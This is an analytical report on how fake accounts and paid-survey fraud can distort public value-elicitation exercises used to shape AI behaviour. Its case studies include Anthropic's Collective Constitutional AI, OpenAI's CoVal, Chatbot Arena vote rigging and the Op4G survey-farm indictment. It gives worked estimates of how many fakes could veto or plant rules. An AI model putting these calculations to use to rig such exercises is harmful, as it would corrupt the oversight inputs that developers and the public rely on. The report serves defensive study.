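# Fake accounts and incentive gaming in paid platforms that collect people's values to guide AI

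## What paid value elicitation is and how fake accounts attack it

Value elicitation means collecting people's judgements about what should be done and, in this report, mostly about how artificial intelligence (AI) should behave. A developer might ask whether a chatbot should take a side in a political dispute, or how bluntly it should correct a conspiracy theory. Companies, public bodies and researchers ask such questions through surveys, votes, rankings and structured online debates. In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), for example, about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked alternative chatbot answers, and the company then adopted some changes to the document that sets out how its models should behave.

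Many organisers pay participants to attract people who would otherwise not take part. Edwards, Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Methods to increase response to postal and electronic questionnaires*, pooled randomised trials and found that money almost doubles the odds of a reply to an electronic questionnaire. But payment also rewards anyone who can pass for several people. A fake account is one that does not express the independent view of one real person. It may be run by software, duplicate another account or use a rented identity. Ng, Erdembileg and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing Rigor in Online Health Surveys Through the Reduction of Fraudulent Data*, cite a survey in which only 197 of 1,281 respondents were real, and the fake answers created some statistical relationships and hid others.

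### Where attackers enter a paid exercise

In a paid value elicitation exercise, the organiser recruits participants, screens them, asks about their values, pays them, aggregates their answers and uses the result to guide AI. An attacker can exploit any of these steps.

Recruitment often starts with a public link and an advertised reward, and both can spread beyond the intended participants. *Exploring Methods to Mitigate Fraud in Web-Based Surveys* (Ennis, Renner and colleagues, 2025) compared four Australian and Canadian surveys of family planning patients and clinicians. All four paid participants and used a generic link, and the research teams removed between 16% and 45% of respondents. One Australian team saw a four-day influx of supposed doctors and nurses whose names did not match their email addresses, then learned that someone had advertised the surveys in private Facebook groups.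 *Battling the Bots and Defending Against Fraudulent Responses* reports that fraud in an international survey of people with long COVID fell substantially once the researchers recruited only through monitored private groups and stopped mentioning payment. The researchers add that not mentioning payment can make the sample less diverse.

Screening combines eligibility questions with technical checks such as a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that should be easy for people and hard for software. Attackers lie on the eligibility questions and use paid services or software to get past the technical checks. One Canadian survey in the comparison by Ennis and colleagues recruited abortion providers through professional bodies, opened with a CAPTCHA and did not mention its 50-dollar gift certificate in the invitations. It still received combinations of answers that were impossible under medical rules. The Australian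 clinician survey used a stronger check, in which staff matched each name and postcode against the public register of health practitioners.

At the asking stage, what a fake account can do depends on the format. In a multiple-choice vote, it can only add votes. *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (Goldberg, Acosta-Navas and colleagues, 2024) places collective dialogue systems such as Polis and Remesh somewhere between surveys and focus groups. Participants in these systems write statements and vote on one another's, so a fake account can also shape what honest people vote on. Free text has a further weakness even without fake accounts, because people can answer with slogans. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) gives the example of "Family Values", which may signal loyalty to a political camp more than a personal value. Such slogans make the result easier for lobbyists to steer.

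People who run duplicate accounts profit when they are paid, but payment details can also expose them, since a repeated email address can link several accounts to one person. Privacy protections can prevent this check. The abortion-provider survey kept payment details separate from answers to protect its respondents, so the team had to look for fraud in the patterns of the answers.

The aggregation rule, the formula that combines individual answers into a collective result, determines how much influence each extra account adds. In a plain vote, sixteen accounts have sixteen times the influence of one. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), which OpenAI researchers built from crowd-written criteria for chatbot answers, includes a scoring rule that limits this advantage. Under that rule, a criterion's weight grows with the fourth root of the number of people who rated it, so sixteen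 raters give it only twice the weight that one would for the same average rating. Fake accounts can still raise or lower the average rating.

The organiser then has to act on the result, and an attacker who cannot steer it may try to discredit it instead. According to Ennis and colleagues, some survey fraudsters want only to invalidate the findings. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, sorts manipulation by who counts as a member of society, how the organiser measures their values and how the values are combined. Insiders who design the process can bias all three more easily than outsiders, without fake accounts, by asking loaded questions or choosing a population that suits their aims.

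### Douceur's result

Computer scientists encountered the problem of fake accounts in networks where machines share work with strangers. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) named the forging of multiple identities by one participant after a book about a woman diagnosed with dissociative identity disorder. In value elicitation, a Sybil attack occurs when one person or group controls many accounts in a system that treats each account as a separate person.

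Douceur distinguishes an entity, the actual participant, from an identity, which is what appears in the system. A system that cannot physically observe its participants has three possible sources of information about them: a trusted agency, its own tests, and reports from other participants. Douceur's proofs concern systems without a trusted agency.

A system that relies on its own tests can confirm that two identities belong to different entities only by having them do something together that one entity could not do alone. The test must be easy enough for the weakest honest participant to pass, so an attacker with ρ times that participant's resources can pass it for at least ρ identities (rounded down). Unless the system tests everyone simultaneously, the attacker can present an unlimited number of identities by reusing the same resources for each. An online survey that stays open for three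 weeks has this weakness, since one person can pass the screening on Monday and again on Tuesday.

Requiring existing members to vouch for newcomers does not keep fake accounts out. If a newcomer needs q members to vouch for them, attackers who obtain q accepted identities can vouch for as many more as they like. If honest members carry out their own checks at different times, even an attacker with minimal resources can get one group after another to vouch for them under different names.

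Sybil attacks are therefore always possible without a trusted authority unless three conditions all hold: all participants have nearly identical resources, the system validates all identities at the same time, and the number of vouchers required exceeds the number of bad participants. Douceur considers these conditions unrealistic for any large system. They seem no more realistic for a public survey, where some respondents have far more phones and time than others.

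The authority can be a company rather than a government office. A website that sends a code to a mobile number relies on phone companies to make numbers scarce, whether or not its designers realize it. Douceur warns that such implicit reliance is fragile because a change elsewhere can remove the scarcity.

An organiser also can't always tell from the answers alone which ones are independent. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) proves that the content of reports is not always enough to separate copies from independent observations, because independent sources may produce identical reports and a single source may be reworked into very different ones. This is a serious problem for questions of value, where thousands of people may sincerely give the same short answer and deleting near-duplicates would remove some of their views.

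An attack that is possible may still not be worth its cost. *Quantifying resistance to the Sybil attack* argues that an attack is profitable only when the ratio of the goal's value to the cost of identities exceeds a critical value, which differs between applications. Applying this idea to paid surveys requires knowing what the attacker wants.

### Attackers who want the money and attackers who want the result

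A reward-seeking attacker wants the payment and does not care about the result. The main example is survey farms, which complete paid surveys in bulk under false or multiple identities. An outcome-seeking attacker wants to change the result, and may collect the payment as well. Examples would include a company that hopes for looser rules on its product, or a political group that wants chatbots to favour its positions.

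The right defence depends on whether attackers want money or influence over the result. Ng and colleagues report that one study cut bot responses from 633 to 23 by offering a raffle instead of a guaranteed payment, possibly because operators program bots to look for guaranteed money. This is only one study, and the effect may depend on bot operators' habits. A raffle with the same average payout would be worth just as much to a fake-account farm willing to wait for its winnings. It would also do little to deter someone who wants to influence the result.

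Some people game the incentive with only one account. They rush, lie about their age or occupation to qualify, or let a chatbot answer for them. Requiring proof that each account belongs to a different person does not prevent this, because their accounts already meet that requirement. A real voter may also misstate a preference to get a better outcome. Social choice theorists call this tactical voting, and Baum notes their finding that under common conditions no design can remove the incentive for it.

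### What a fake vote costs

A small model shows how payment changes the attack. It is an illustration, not a published result. Creating an account and answering through it costs the attacker c. The account passes the organiser's checks with probability p, and if it passes, the attacker receives r and the answer enters the count. The attacker needs on average 1/p attempts for each success, so the net cost of one counted fake is

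c/p − r.

When r exceeds c/p this is negative, and a survey farm makes a profit on every counted account.

The effect on the result depends on how the fakes answer. If fakes make up a share f of the counted answers, true support for a proposal is θ and support among the fakes is a, then

measured support = (1 − f)θ + fa.

A reward-seeking attacker who clicks at random between yes and no has a = 0.5. This pulls a 55% majority towards 50% but does not, on average, push it below. Random clicking distorts measured support for rare views more. If 2% of people hold an opinion and a tenth of the answers are random, measured support is 6.8%. An outcome-seeking attacker who wants to reverse the 55% majority sets a = 0, and then needs a fake share of just over 9%.

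Suppose 1,000 honest people vote if the organiser pays them $5 each, and 200 vote if it pays nothing. In both cases, 55% vote in favour. The paid vote is 550 to 450, so an attacker needs 101 fake votes against to reverse it. The unpaid vote is 110 to 90, so 21 fake votes are enough. Suppose also that each attempt to cast a fake vote costs the attacker $3.

| Chance of passing the checks | Paid vote, 101 fakes | Unpaid vote, 21 fakes |
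|---|---|---|
| p = 0.9 | attacker earns about $168 | attacker spends $70 |
| p = 0.2 | attacker spends $1,010 | attacker spends $315 |

When checks are weak, the organiser's payments fund the attack on its own vote. With strong checks, the same payments more than triple the attacker's costs, because they attract honest voters whom the attacker must outnumber. Attacking a paid vote stops being profitable once p falls below 0.6, but it costs more than attacking an unpaid vote only when p is below about 0.48.

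The fivefold rise in honest turnout is a generous assumption. Abdelazeem, Hamdallah and colleagues (2023), in *Does usage of monetary incentive impact the involvement in surveys?*, pooled 46 randomised trials and found that money raises response rates by about 25%. At that rate, payment would increase turnout from 200 voters to 250, and about 26 fakes would reverse the result. At p = 0.2, the paid attack would cost $260, compared with $315 for the unpaid one, and payment would make the attack more expensive only if p fell below roughly 0.12. The trials measured replies from people researchers had already contacted, so an open website that starts recruiting through a paid panel might gain far more voters. But if payment attracts few extra voters, the organiser needs very good checks for it to make the attack more expensive.

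One part of c is the cost of verifying a fake account by text message. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives the average price in the year to July 2025: $4.93 in Japan, $3.24 in Australia, $0.26 in the United States and $0.10 in the United Kingdom. When the researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large supplier and over 90% with another. Much of the gap came from whether the SIM cards were virtual or physical. At the average US price, even with a 21% success rate, a working verification costs about $1.24, well under a $5 reward. A phone check alone will not stop a farm in that market, although c also includes the cost of answering. Software lowers that cost too, and *Dynamic Optical Test for Bot Identification (DOT-BI)* (2025) notes that bots on paid survey platforms can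 be lucrative when computing costs fall well below the payouts.

Reuse lowers c further. In *Scarcity Is Not Enough*, Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026) study open systems that tie influence to a scarce resource. They prove that the cost of holding many identities over many rounds grows more slowly than the number of identities times the number of rounds if influence is additive and an attacker can divide the resource, move it between identities and reuse it later. Phone numbers come close to meeting these conditions, since one SIM card can serve hundreds of platforms, according to the University of Cambridge team. In the example above, an account that costs $3 and works in six separate exercises costs 50 cents per exercise. Even at p = 0.2, a counted fake then costs $2.50 before payment, so a $5 reward makes the attack profitable again.

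Defences act on different terms of the formula. Proof of personhood is meant to show that an account belongs to a human who has no other account in the system. It aims to lower p and raise c for every account after the first. Peer prediction pays people according to how their answers relate statistically to other people's answers, so completing a form no longer guarantees r. Sortition chooses participants by lot from a population list, so opening more accounts does not get an attacker more invitations.

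## Public input for AI models at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI, the developers of Claude and ChatGPT, have each asked about 1,000 people how their models should behave. Their published reports describe careless and unusable answers but no deliberate attack. The reports give enough detail to estimate how many fake accounts an attack would have needed and to identify steps that might have stopped it.

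### Collective Constitutional AI

Anthropic trains Claude with a method called Constitutional AI. The company writes a list of principles, known as a constitution, and a grader model uses them to pick the better of two answers to each prompt. Those choices guide the training. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, ran an experiment in which members of the American public supplied the principles.

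*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024) reports that the survey company PureSpectrum recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region. It reports that the raters who later compared the finished models were paid at least $15.50 an hour, but gives no figure for the people who wrote and voted on the rules, so an outsider can't work out whether a fake account would have made a profit.

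To take part, applicants had to pick "Generative AI/Chat GPT" in two screening questions, first from a list of topics they had recently discussed with friends or family, and again from a list of subjects they had read news about. The other options included TikTok, food and the 2024 elections, so the right answer was not obvious, but anyone who guessed it could still lie.

The team added this filter because pilots without it went badly. One pilot participant submitted a statement that began "The first time you have a chance at the top" and never made a point. It reads like a string of phone keyboard suggestions. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023) attributes such statements to confusion, while Huang and colleagues call them "spammy". The text alone does not show which it was, because a confused person and someone rushing to finish can write the same sentence.

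The participants then wrote statements in Polis, the online dialogue system, and voted to agree, disagree or pass. The organisers supplied 21 starting statements. They also changed Polis so that people had to cast 30 votes before adding a statement, or vote on every available statement if there were fewer than 30. This reduced duplicates and nonsense, and would have slowed an attacker trying to plant statements. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 34 per person.

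The Collective Intelligence Project alone moderated the statements, using criteria the two organisations agreed beforehand. It removed hateful, nonsensical, duplicate, irrelevant or technically impossible statements, leaving 275.

Anthropic also removed "invalid participants and comments" from the data. In its announcement, it did not define "invalid" or say how many people this affected, but referred readers to a code repository for details. It said the final numbers differ only slightly from the raw ones, which suggests that it removed few participants or comments. Its sample may have been much cleaner than those in the family planning surveys that Ennis and colleagues compared, or it may have checked less strictly.

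To turn the surviving statements into a constitution, the researchers ranked them by how much support they had in both of the opinion groups Polis had found. They took statements from the top until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution, then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions to the grader.

About half the concepts in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public version put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and found almost identical scores in language and mathematics. The model trained on the public constitution showed less bias in all nine categories of a test for social stereotypes.

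Both were small research models. The Claude models that customers used still relied on a constitution that Anthropic's staff had curated, so an attacker who wanted to influence the outcome had little to gain in 2023. A similar exercise that set the rules for a widely used chatbot would be a much more attractive target.

### What the two-group threshold blocks

Polis sorts participants by how they vote. It places people with similar voting records near one another on a two-dimensional map and then divides the map into clusters. In Anthropic's exercise it found two clusters, A and B. The score for a statement, which Polis calls group-aware consensus, is

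P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B).

The lowest score among statements included in the constitution was 0.723. To reach that score, a statement equally popular in both groups needed about 85% agreement in each, and one that everybody in group A supported still needed 72% agreement in group B.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 70 honest people from each of the two groups vote on a statement. The total of 140 votes is close to the average of 139 per statement if all 38,252 votes had gone to the 275 surviving statements. The table compares the number of fake accounts an attacker needs under a simple majority and under the two-group threshold, using raw proportions and assuming that the fake accounts do not alter the groups themselves.

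| Attacker's aim | Simple majority | Two-group threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Pass a statement that 40% of each group supports | 29 fakes | 422 fakes |
| Block a statement that 90% of each group supports | 112 fakes | 9 fakes |

The threshold makes it very hard to force an unpopular rule into the constitution. The 422 accounts would have to split evenly, with half imitating one group's voting record and half the other's. But nine accounts are enough to remove a rule that almost everyone wants. Under one rule in the public constitution, the grader had to prefer the answer "least likely to be used for scams", and a group of scammers could have removed that rule just by voting against it.

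A large bloc of fake accounts that vote identically might become a third group. The formula would then multiply by that group's agreement too, so the bloc could veto any statement by voting against it.

Honest voting under this threshold also favours statements that nobody has a reason to oppose. One rule that passed was to choose the response with "the most good qualities", which gives a grader almost no guidance. Statements on real disagreements failed, including one that put the common good above individual rights and another that put individual liberty above collective welfare. The threshold also excluded some junk, such as a proposal that AI should be an ordained minister.

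### OpenAI's collective alignment study

In its August 2025 study, OpenAI asked participants to review between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where reasonable people might want different answers. For each prompt, they ranked four possible responses, explained their ranking, scored some ready-made criteria for a good response and could write their own. OpenAI generated three of the responses to represent different opinions, and the fourth came from its GPT-4o model. OpenAI did not ask participants to read the Model Spec, its document on how its models should behave.

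About a third of the participants lived in the United States. Participants had to read English but could write their explanations in their native language. OpenAI does not report what it paid them or how it checked their identities.

The researchers compared the crowd's views with the Model Spec by having a reasoning model rank the same responses according to the Spec. People agreed with that ranking about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

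The team then tried two ways of turning disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec. In the automated version, a reasoning model suggested changes and kept those that brought its ranking closer to the crowd's. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted proposals, and a reasoning model checked whether participants' written explanations supported them.

Coordinated fake accounts could distort the results of both versions. The automated process cannot detect when a disagreement comes from one person with many accounts, so it would try to resolve it like any other. The written explanations are harder to fake in bulk by hand, but a chatbot can produce them easily. The researcher working by hand is somewhat more likely to notice a pattern. OpenAI found that this manual approach picked up nuances the automated one missed, such as participants wanting the model to recognise indirect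 signs of suicidal intent, but that it would not scale well to larger crowds.

Finally, every proposal went to OpenAI's internal reviewers. One change they adopted clarified that the models may write political content on any topic for a broad audience, provided it does not exploit the characteristics of particular people or groups for manipulation. They did not adopt two others that participants had supported. One would have allowed more political content tailored to particular audiences, which OpenAI thought could enable large-scale targeted persuasion. The other would have allowed erotica for consenting adults, which the company put off for further research.

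Neither the public nor an attacker can outvote these reviewers, however many accounts the attacker controls. The reviewers turned down requests from the participants OpenAI had recruited, and they would presumably have done the same if the support for those requests had been fake.

### What a fake rating is worth in CoVal

In January 2026, Hitzig and colleagues published CoVal, the set of criteria from this study. For each prompt, each participant rated six ready-made criteria from −10 (the model should avoid this) to +10 (the model should do this). Participants who wrote their own criteria rated those too, but nobody else saw them.

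The researchers used language-model classifiers to remove entries such as "Yes" and "+1", criteria that contradicted themselves, and unclear or irrelevant text. This left 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria, with an average of 16.7 participants per prompt. This kind of filtering catches people who put in no effort, but a fake account that submitted a clear, relevant criterion would pass, perhaps more easily than an honest participant who writes badly.

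CoVal scores a chatbot's answer by adding up the contributions of the criteria it satisfies and dividing by the highest achievable total. Each criterion contributes

mean rating × (number of raters)^¼.

The calculations below apply this published formula to invented ratings. They are not results from the CoVal study.

If 17 people rate a ready-made criterion +4, it contributes 4 × 17^¼, or about 8.1. A criterion that one participant writes and rates +10 contributes 10, so a single account can give its own criterion more weight than 17 moderately enthusiastic people give a ready-made one.

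The fourth root limits the advantage of extra accounts only when they rate the same item. If seven fake accounts rate one shared criterion +10, it contributes about 16, but if each account words the criterion slightly differently, the seven versions contribute 70 in total.

The effect on the final score is smaller than readers may infer from these numbers, because a prompt has about 15 criteria on average. If a prompt has six shared criteria worth 8.1 each and nine that individuals wrote and rated +8, the highest achievable total is about 121. Adding one planted criterion worth 10 would make it just under 8% of the new total.

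An attacker might instead want to reverse a criterion that other people support. If 17 people rate it +4, seven fake accounts rating it −10 are enough to pull the mean just below zero. Getting seven accounts assigned to the right prompt is much harder. If the study randomly assigns each participant 20 of the 986 prompts, an account has about a 2% chance of seeing a given prompt. The attacker needs roughly 345 accounts to expect seven on the chosen prompt, and about 520 for a 90% chance of at least seven.

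The earlier cost model assumed $3 per attempt and a one-in-five chance of passing the checks. At those rates, getting 345 accounts through would cost an attacker $5,175, not counting any payment the attacker receives. The true cost might be higher because each account would have to complete 20 prompts, or much lower if software did the work.

The attack would be easier if the organiser closed recruitment at 1,000 people, because each fake account would then take an honest person's place. Five fakes among 17 raters would be enough, which requires about 247 accounts. Random assignment also protects only against an attacker with a single target. The 345 accounts would place an average of seven fakes on every prompt in the study, and an attacker with a general aim, such as making chatbots less willing to give both sides of an argument, could use all of them.

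Hitzig and colleagues also made a condensed version, CoVal-core, which has up to four criteria per prompt. Language models rewrite every criterion as something the answer should do. They then merge criteria that mean the same thing and choose compatible ones with the highest average ratings. People review the results.

The merging step should catch seven rewordings of one demand. The distilled version would also weaken the attack by seven hostile raters. They could lower the criterion's mean to about −0.1 and so remove it, but its rewritten opposite would average only 0.1 and would almost certainly miss the top four. To lower the mean to −4, they would need 23 fake raters on the prompt, which would require more than 1,100 accounts.

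A single planted criterion is a bigger problem for the distilled version. Selection depends on average ratings, so a criterion that one person rated +10 could rank above one that 17 people rated +4 on average, unless the merging step adjusts for this. Once selected, the planted criterion would normally make up a quarter of the score for that prompt. Human reviewers would probably reject an absurd or openly malicious criterion, but they would have little reason to reject a planted one that requires an answer about universal basic income to discuss inflation first.

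Hitzig and colleagues tested the scores in a second study, with 685 returning participants and 297 new ones from 31 countries. People ranked new answers to 140 of the prompts. When CoVal scored one answer above another, individual participants agreed a little over 60% of the time, whether they were returning or new. The distilled scores matched the crowd's combined ordering for 76% of pairs.

The similar results in the second study are good evidence that the original ratings were not mostly noise. The new participants' results matter because any fake accounts in the first study could have returned for the second. But the test would probably miss an attack on one prompt, because it covered only 14% of the prompts and a single distorted prompt among 140 would barely change the average.

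### Later exercises and the companies' current documents

OpenAI describes a continuing role for public input in the Model Spec. In February 2025, it was running pilot studies with around 1,000 people and said it wanted to consider much broader input. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) reports many changes based on feedback forms, public criticism and "deliberate efforts to gather democratic inputs". Anyone at the company can propose a change, and staff from several departments approve the final text. The second CoVal study recruited new people to test the scoring method, not to propose changes to the Spec.

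The feedback forms and public criticism may be easier to flood than the collective alignment study, since an attacker does not need a place on a panel. They also pay nothing, so they should not attract survey farms. Staff still have to be persuaded by what they read, so repeating a bad argument many times might not influence them much.

Public input is harder to link to Anthropic's current constitution, which replaced the earlier one in January 2026. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) describes the document as a crucial part of training that directly shapes Claude's behaviour. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* credits many people "at Anthropic and beyond", as well as several Claude models. That phrase could equally refer to members of the public or invited experts, so it does not show that the 2023 vote had any lasting effect.

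Anthropic has since run much larger exercises of a different kind. In December 2025 it invited Claude users to talk to an AI interviewer about their hopes and fears, and nearly 81,000 took part. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that they came from 159 countries and spoke 70 languages. A survey of 51,993 Americans, called the Anthropic Public Record, followed in June 2026. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic 5.2万人调查大曝光！美国人对AI已达成共识* (2026), the survey included people who had never used AI, and Anthropic weighted the answers to match the census by age, gender, education and race.

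Neither exercise asked people to vote on rules for Claude. The interviews may still influence its behaviour, since Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* describes using findings from its studies and interviews to change the model. An attacker would find the interviews hard to exploit, because eighty fake ones would be only 0.1% of the total and no published formula turns an interview into a change. The lack of a formula also makes it harder for honest participants to tell whether anyone acted on what they said.

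### Vote rigging on chatbot rankings

The public also influences AI developers through rankings. On Chatbot Arena, visitors compare answers from two unnamed chatbots and vote for the better one. The site combines the votes into a public ranking. Developers advertise high positions, so they have a motive to cheat.

Two teams tested in 2025 how many votes it would take to change a model's rank on Chatbot Arena. Min, Pang and colleagues, in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, ran simulations with about 1.7 million past votes and found that a few hundred new ones could raise a chosen model's position. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* estimated, also from a simulation, that changing the ranking would take roughly a thousand votes. Neither result shows that anyone rigged the live ranking, and stronger checks on voters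 would make rigging harder. But because close competitors can change places after a very small shift, a large total number of votes gives less protection than it seems to.

Ordinary voters on Chatbot Arena are unpaid. Yupp, a similar platform, paid users to compare answers, which gave reward-seeking attackers a reason to vote too.

### Manipulation by the organiser

Attackers who use fake accounts have to work within rules the organiser has chosen. Baum points out that the organiser must choose them before it has any collective answer to consult. It can't leave the choice to the public without first deciding who the public is and how to count its votes.

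Each decision usually has several reasonable options. An organiser could work out which option leads to the result it prefers and then give a respectable argument for it. Baum calls this choosing "an ethically defensible option for an ethically indefensible reason". It would be very hard to detect, because an honest organiser might make the same choice and give the same argument.

Anthropic's exercise involved many such decisions. The researchers merged three statements against racism and sexism into one principle, partly to avoid giving repeated ideas extra weight. Anthropic acknowledges that keeping the duplicates would in some sense have reflected majority opinion better, and says it is not sure it made the right choice. The moderators also deleted a statement that people with criminal records should have restricted access to AI. The cut-off of 0.723 was set to match the length of Anthropic's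 existing constitution, though a shorter or longer list would have been just as easy to defend.

OpenAI's researchers chose the prompts and generated the responses, so participants could rank only the responses they were given. OpenAI notes that the estimate of how far the public disagreed with the Model Spec depended on which model interpreted the Spec. Company staff then decided which disagreements should lead to changes.

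None of this is evidence that either company rigged its exercise. Both explained their main decisions and released data, which a dishonest organiser would not want to do. Anyone can use the Polis votes to recalculate the constitution with a different threshold. But the data can't show what people excluded by the screening questions would have said, or how participants would have ranked a response that OpenAI never generated.

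Baum compares the worst case to the sham elections that authoritarian governments hold to make their rule look legitimate. A company could likewise use a biased public exercise to claim that its AI follows society's values. Baum expects extensive bias in any system that a company designs to maximise shareholder value. The public seems wary too, as only 15% of Americans in Anthropic's 2026 survey trusted AI companies to manage what they build, according to 凤凰网.

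Identity checks could have confirmed that all of OpenAI's participants were real, separate people, but they would not have reduced its staff's control over the process. Staff chose the prompts, wrote the candidate responses and decided which changes to accept.

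## Survey farms and the trade in worker accounts

Attackers who target paid surveys mainly want the reward. They join opt-in panels, which are pools of people who sign up to answer surveys for money, and finish as many surveys as they can. The best-documented cases involve people, though for several years researchers blamed software for much of this activity.

### The people behind the "bots" on Mechanical Turk

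Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) is a website where people earn small sums for short tasks, including academic surveys. In 2018, researchers who recruited there became alarmed about poor answers they thought came from bots. Moss calls this the "bot scare" in *AI and the Future of Survey Fraud*.

The bot theory lasted for years. In 2022, Webb and Tangney reported that fewer than 3% of their MTurk responses came from humans. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the researcher Justin Sulik objects that they used raw data without the usual quality checks and counted people who never finished. They also treated failed attention checks as a sign of bots, although people fail them too, especially in long, boring, badly paid surveys. Sulik expects 5% to 10% of answers to be junk, depending on the platform.

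Leib Litman, a cofounder of the survey company CloudResearch, and his colleagues tested whether bots were behind poor survey answers in studies between 2018 and 2023. They showed pictures of objects that have different names in American and Indian English to MTurk workers with a history of poor answers. Of these workers, 96% gave the Indian name, such as "brinjal" for an eggplant. Their mistakes also looked human, since they said yes more often than no and guessed a lower height for Mount Everest after seeing a low number.

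The team then invited suspicious respondents to video interviews and found people living abroad, often with weak English, who wanted the survey payment. This is strong evidence about the accounts the team examined, but software could have run accounts whose owners never came to an interview. The studies also ended in 2023, before AI agents that can complete a whole survey became a serious concern.

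Estimates of how much online survey data is bad vary widely. Moss mentions a finding that about 40% of responses were unreliable, far above Sulik's range. Moss and Litman have a commercial interest in the question, since CloudResearch sells fraud detection. The estimates also depend on whether researchers count fraud, carelessness or both.

### Buying an account or making a new one

Litman found social networks where people share advice on getting into surveys, and Facebook posts offering to buy and sell MTurk worker IDs. Researchers can restrict a survey to workers in one country with a good approval record, so an established account is worth money to a buyer abroad, who gets both the location and the record.

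In the cost model from the first section, a bought account raises p, the chance of passing the organiser's checks. It also adds to the cost c, but the buyer can spread the price over every survey the account completes before the platform closes it. If the seller is a real person who opened only one account, the account passes a check for duplicates at sign-up. Using such an account is a simple form of puppeteering, in which someone controls accounts that real people opened.

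Where accounts are free, attackers can make their own. Northeastern University's *An interview with Jason Radford* (2026) describes fraud at the National Internet Observatory, a research project that asks volunteers to install its apps. In early 2025, people created many accounts and simulated devices to reach a survey that paid $1. Staff noticed only because 100 new participants a day kept joining after the project stopped advertising.

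The data looked normal until the staff examined it closely and found similar email addresses and an unusual number of conservative Democrats and liberal Republicans. Repeated internet addresses were less useful for spotting fraud than the staff had hoped. One survey received 100 responses from the same address, but few of them failed the quality checks, since many people on a mobile network can share an address.

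Radford gives participants the benefit of the doubt over payment, because people from disadvantaged backgrounds are more likely to make honest mistakes that resemble fraud. The team can still leave doubtful answers out of an analysis, or run the analysis with and without them. Paying in doubtful cases is fairer to honest participants, but it also means that a careful survey farm keeps getting paid.

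### Op4G and Slice

Sometimes the survey company runs the farm. In April 2025, US prosecutors unsealed an indictment against eight people over fake data sold by two market research firms, Op4G and Slice. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of New Hampshire says in *Eight Defendants Indicted in International Conspiracy to Bill $10 Million* that senior leaders at Op4G decided in 2014 to raise revenue by fabricating answers.

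Clients hired the firms to run surveys, and the firms paid panel members a small amount for each survey they completed. The conspirators recruited employees, relatives and friends, whom they called "ants", to take surveys repeatedly while posing as different people. The ants lived in the United States, Serbia, India, Brazil and elsewhere, and the firms paid them for each fraudulent survey. Some conspirators worked as ants themselves and earned significant sums.

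The *Plea Agreement* (U.S. District Court, District of New Hampshire, 2025) with Ryan Stoudt, a sales executive at Op4G who moved to Slice, describes an email he sent to several conspirators in March 2020 about a survey of adults with psoriasis or psoriatic arthritis who took biologic drugs. The email listed a payout of $6 and a target of 10,000 completed surveys. Stoudt had tried the survey and thought it would take two or three minutes. At three minutes per survey, an ant who received the full $6 would have earned $120 an hour.

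The survey had no open-ended questions, so the ants did not have to write anything. It had separate quotas for people who were taking the drug, had stopped or had never started, and Stoudt noted that the quotas were "based on the response, not the respondent". An ant could presumably count toward any quota by changing a few answers.

Clients checked the data and threw out surveys that someone had finished too quickly or taken repeatedly from one internet address. The conspirators therefore told ants how long to stay on a survey, how to answer the screening questions and how to hide their real internet addresses. They also mixed fake answers with genuine ones, which they called "scrambling the eggs".

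Between 2014 and early 2025, the two firms billed clients more than $10 million for work that included fake data. This work helped generate about 90% of their revenue over the last six years. Stoudt accepted shared liability for at least $9.5 million in restitution.

At least four of the eight defendants have pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud. *Third Man Pleads Guilty*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of New Hampshire, gives sentencing dates in May and June 2026 for Stoudt, Frank Hayden and Daniel Harriman. WZID's *Rye man pleads guilty in multi-million dollar fraud scheme* reports a later plea by Frank Nappo. Neither the WZID article nor Retraction Watch's *Decade-long fraud by market survey firm a ‘gut punch’ for researchers*, published in August 2026, mentions anyone being sentenced. The charges against defendants who have not pleaded guilty remain allegations.

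Retraction Watch credits Kristen Tripphahn with exposing the scheme. She became Op4G's chief operating officer in 2022 and discovered the fraud about six months later. By then it had run for about eight years despite the clients' checks. The alleged victims number at least 64, according to WZID, and include Google, Seattle Children's Hospital and several universities.

The damage to research is hard to measure because nobody can fully separate the fake answers from the real ones. A journal retracted a 2023 study of young adults with cancer after the researchers lost confidence in the data, though they could not show that any of it was fake. The psychologist David Victorson discarded the data from a mindfulness survey and collected new data. The numbers changed slightly, but the main findings stayed the same.

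An organiser who hires a panel company to ask people about AI treats that company as what Douceur calls a trusted agency. The company earns more when it delivers more completed surveys, so its interests can conflict with that role. The Op4G conspirators seem to have cared only about revenue, but they told ants how to answer screening questions, and an attacker who wanted to sway the outcome could tell a similar network how to vote.

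### Why people who say yes to everything inflate rare views

Survey farms' answers do more damage than random answers would. Pew Research Center's *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls from Bogus Respondents* (2020) used more than 60,000 interviews from six online sources. Pew found that about 4% to 7% of respondents in the widely used opt-in sources were bogus, and that these respondents tended to choose positive answers.

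*No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) describes a Pew survey of 11,114 American adults in November 2024 that included four trap questions to which the true answer was almost certainly no. One in ten respondents said they had visited the International Space Station, and 6% said they used Fizzypress, a social network that Pew had invented. In all, 18% said yes to at least one trap question.

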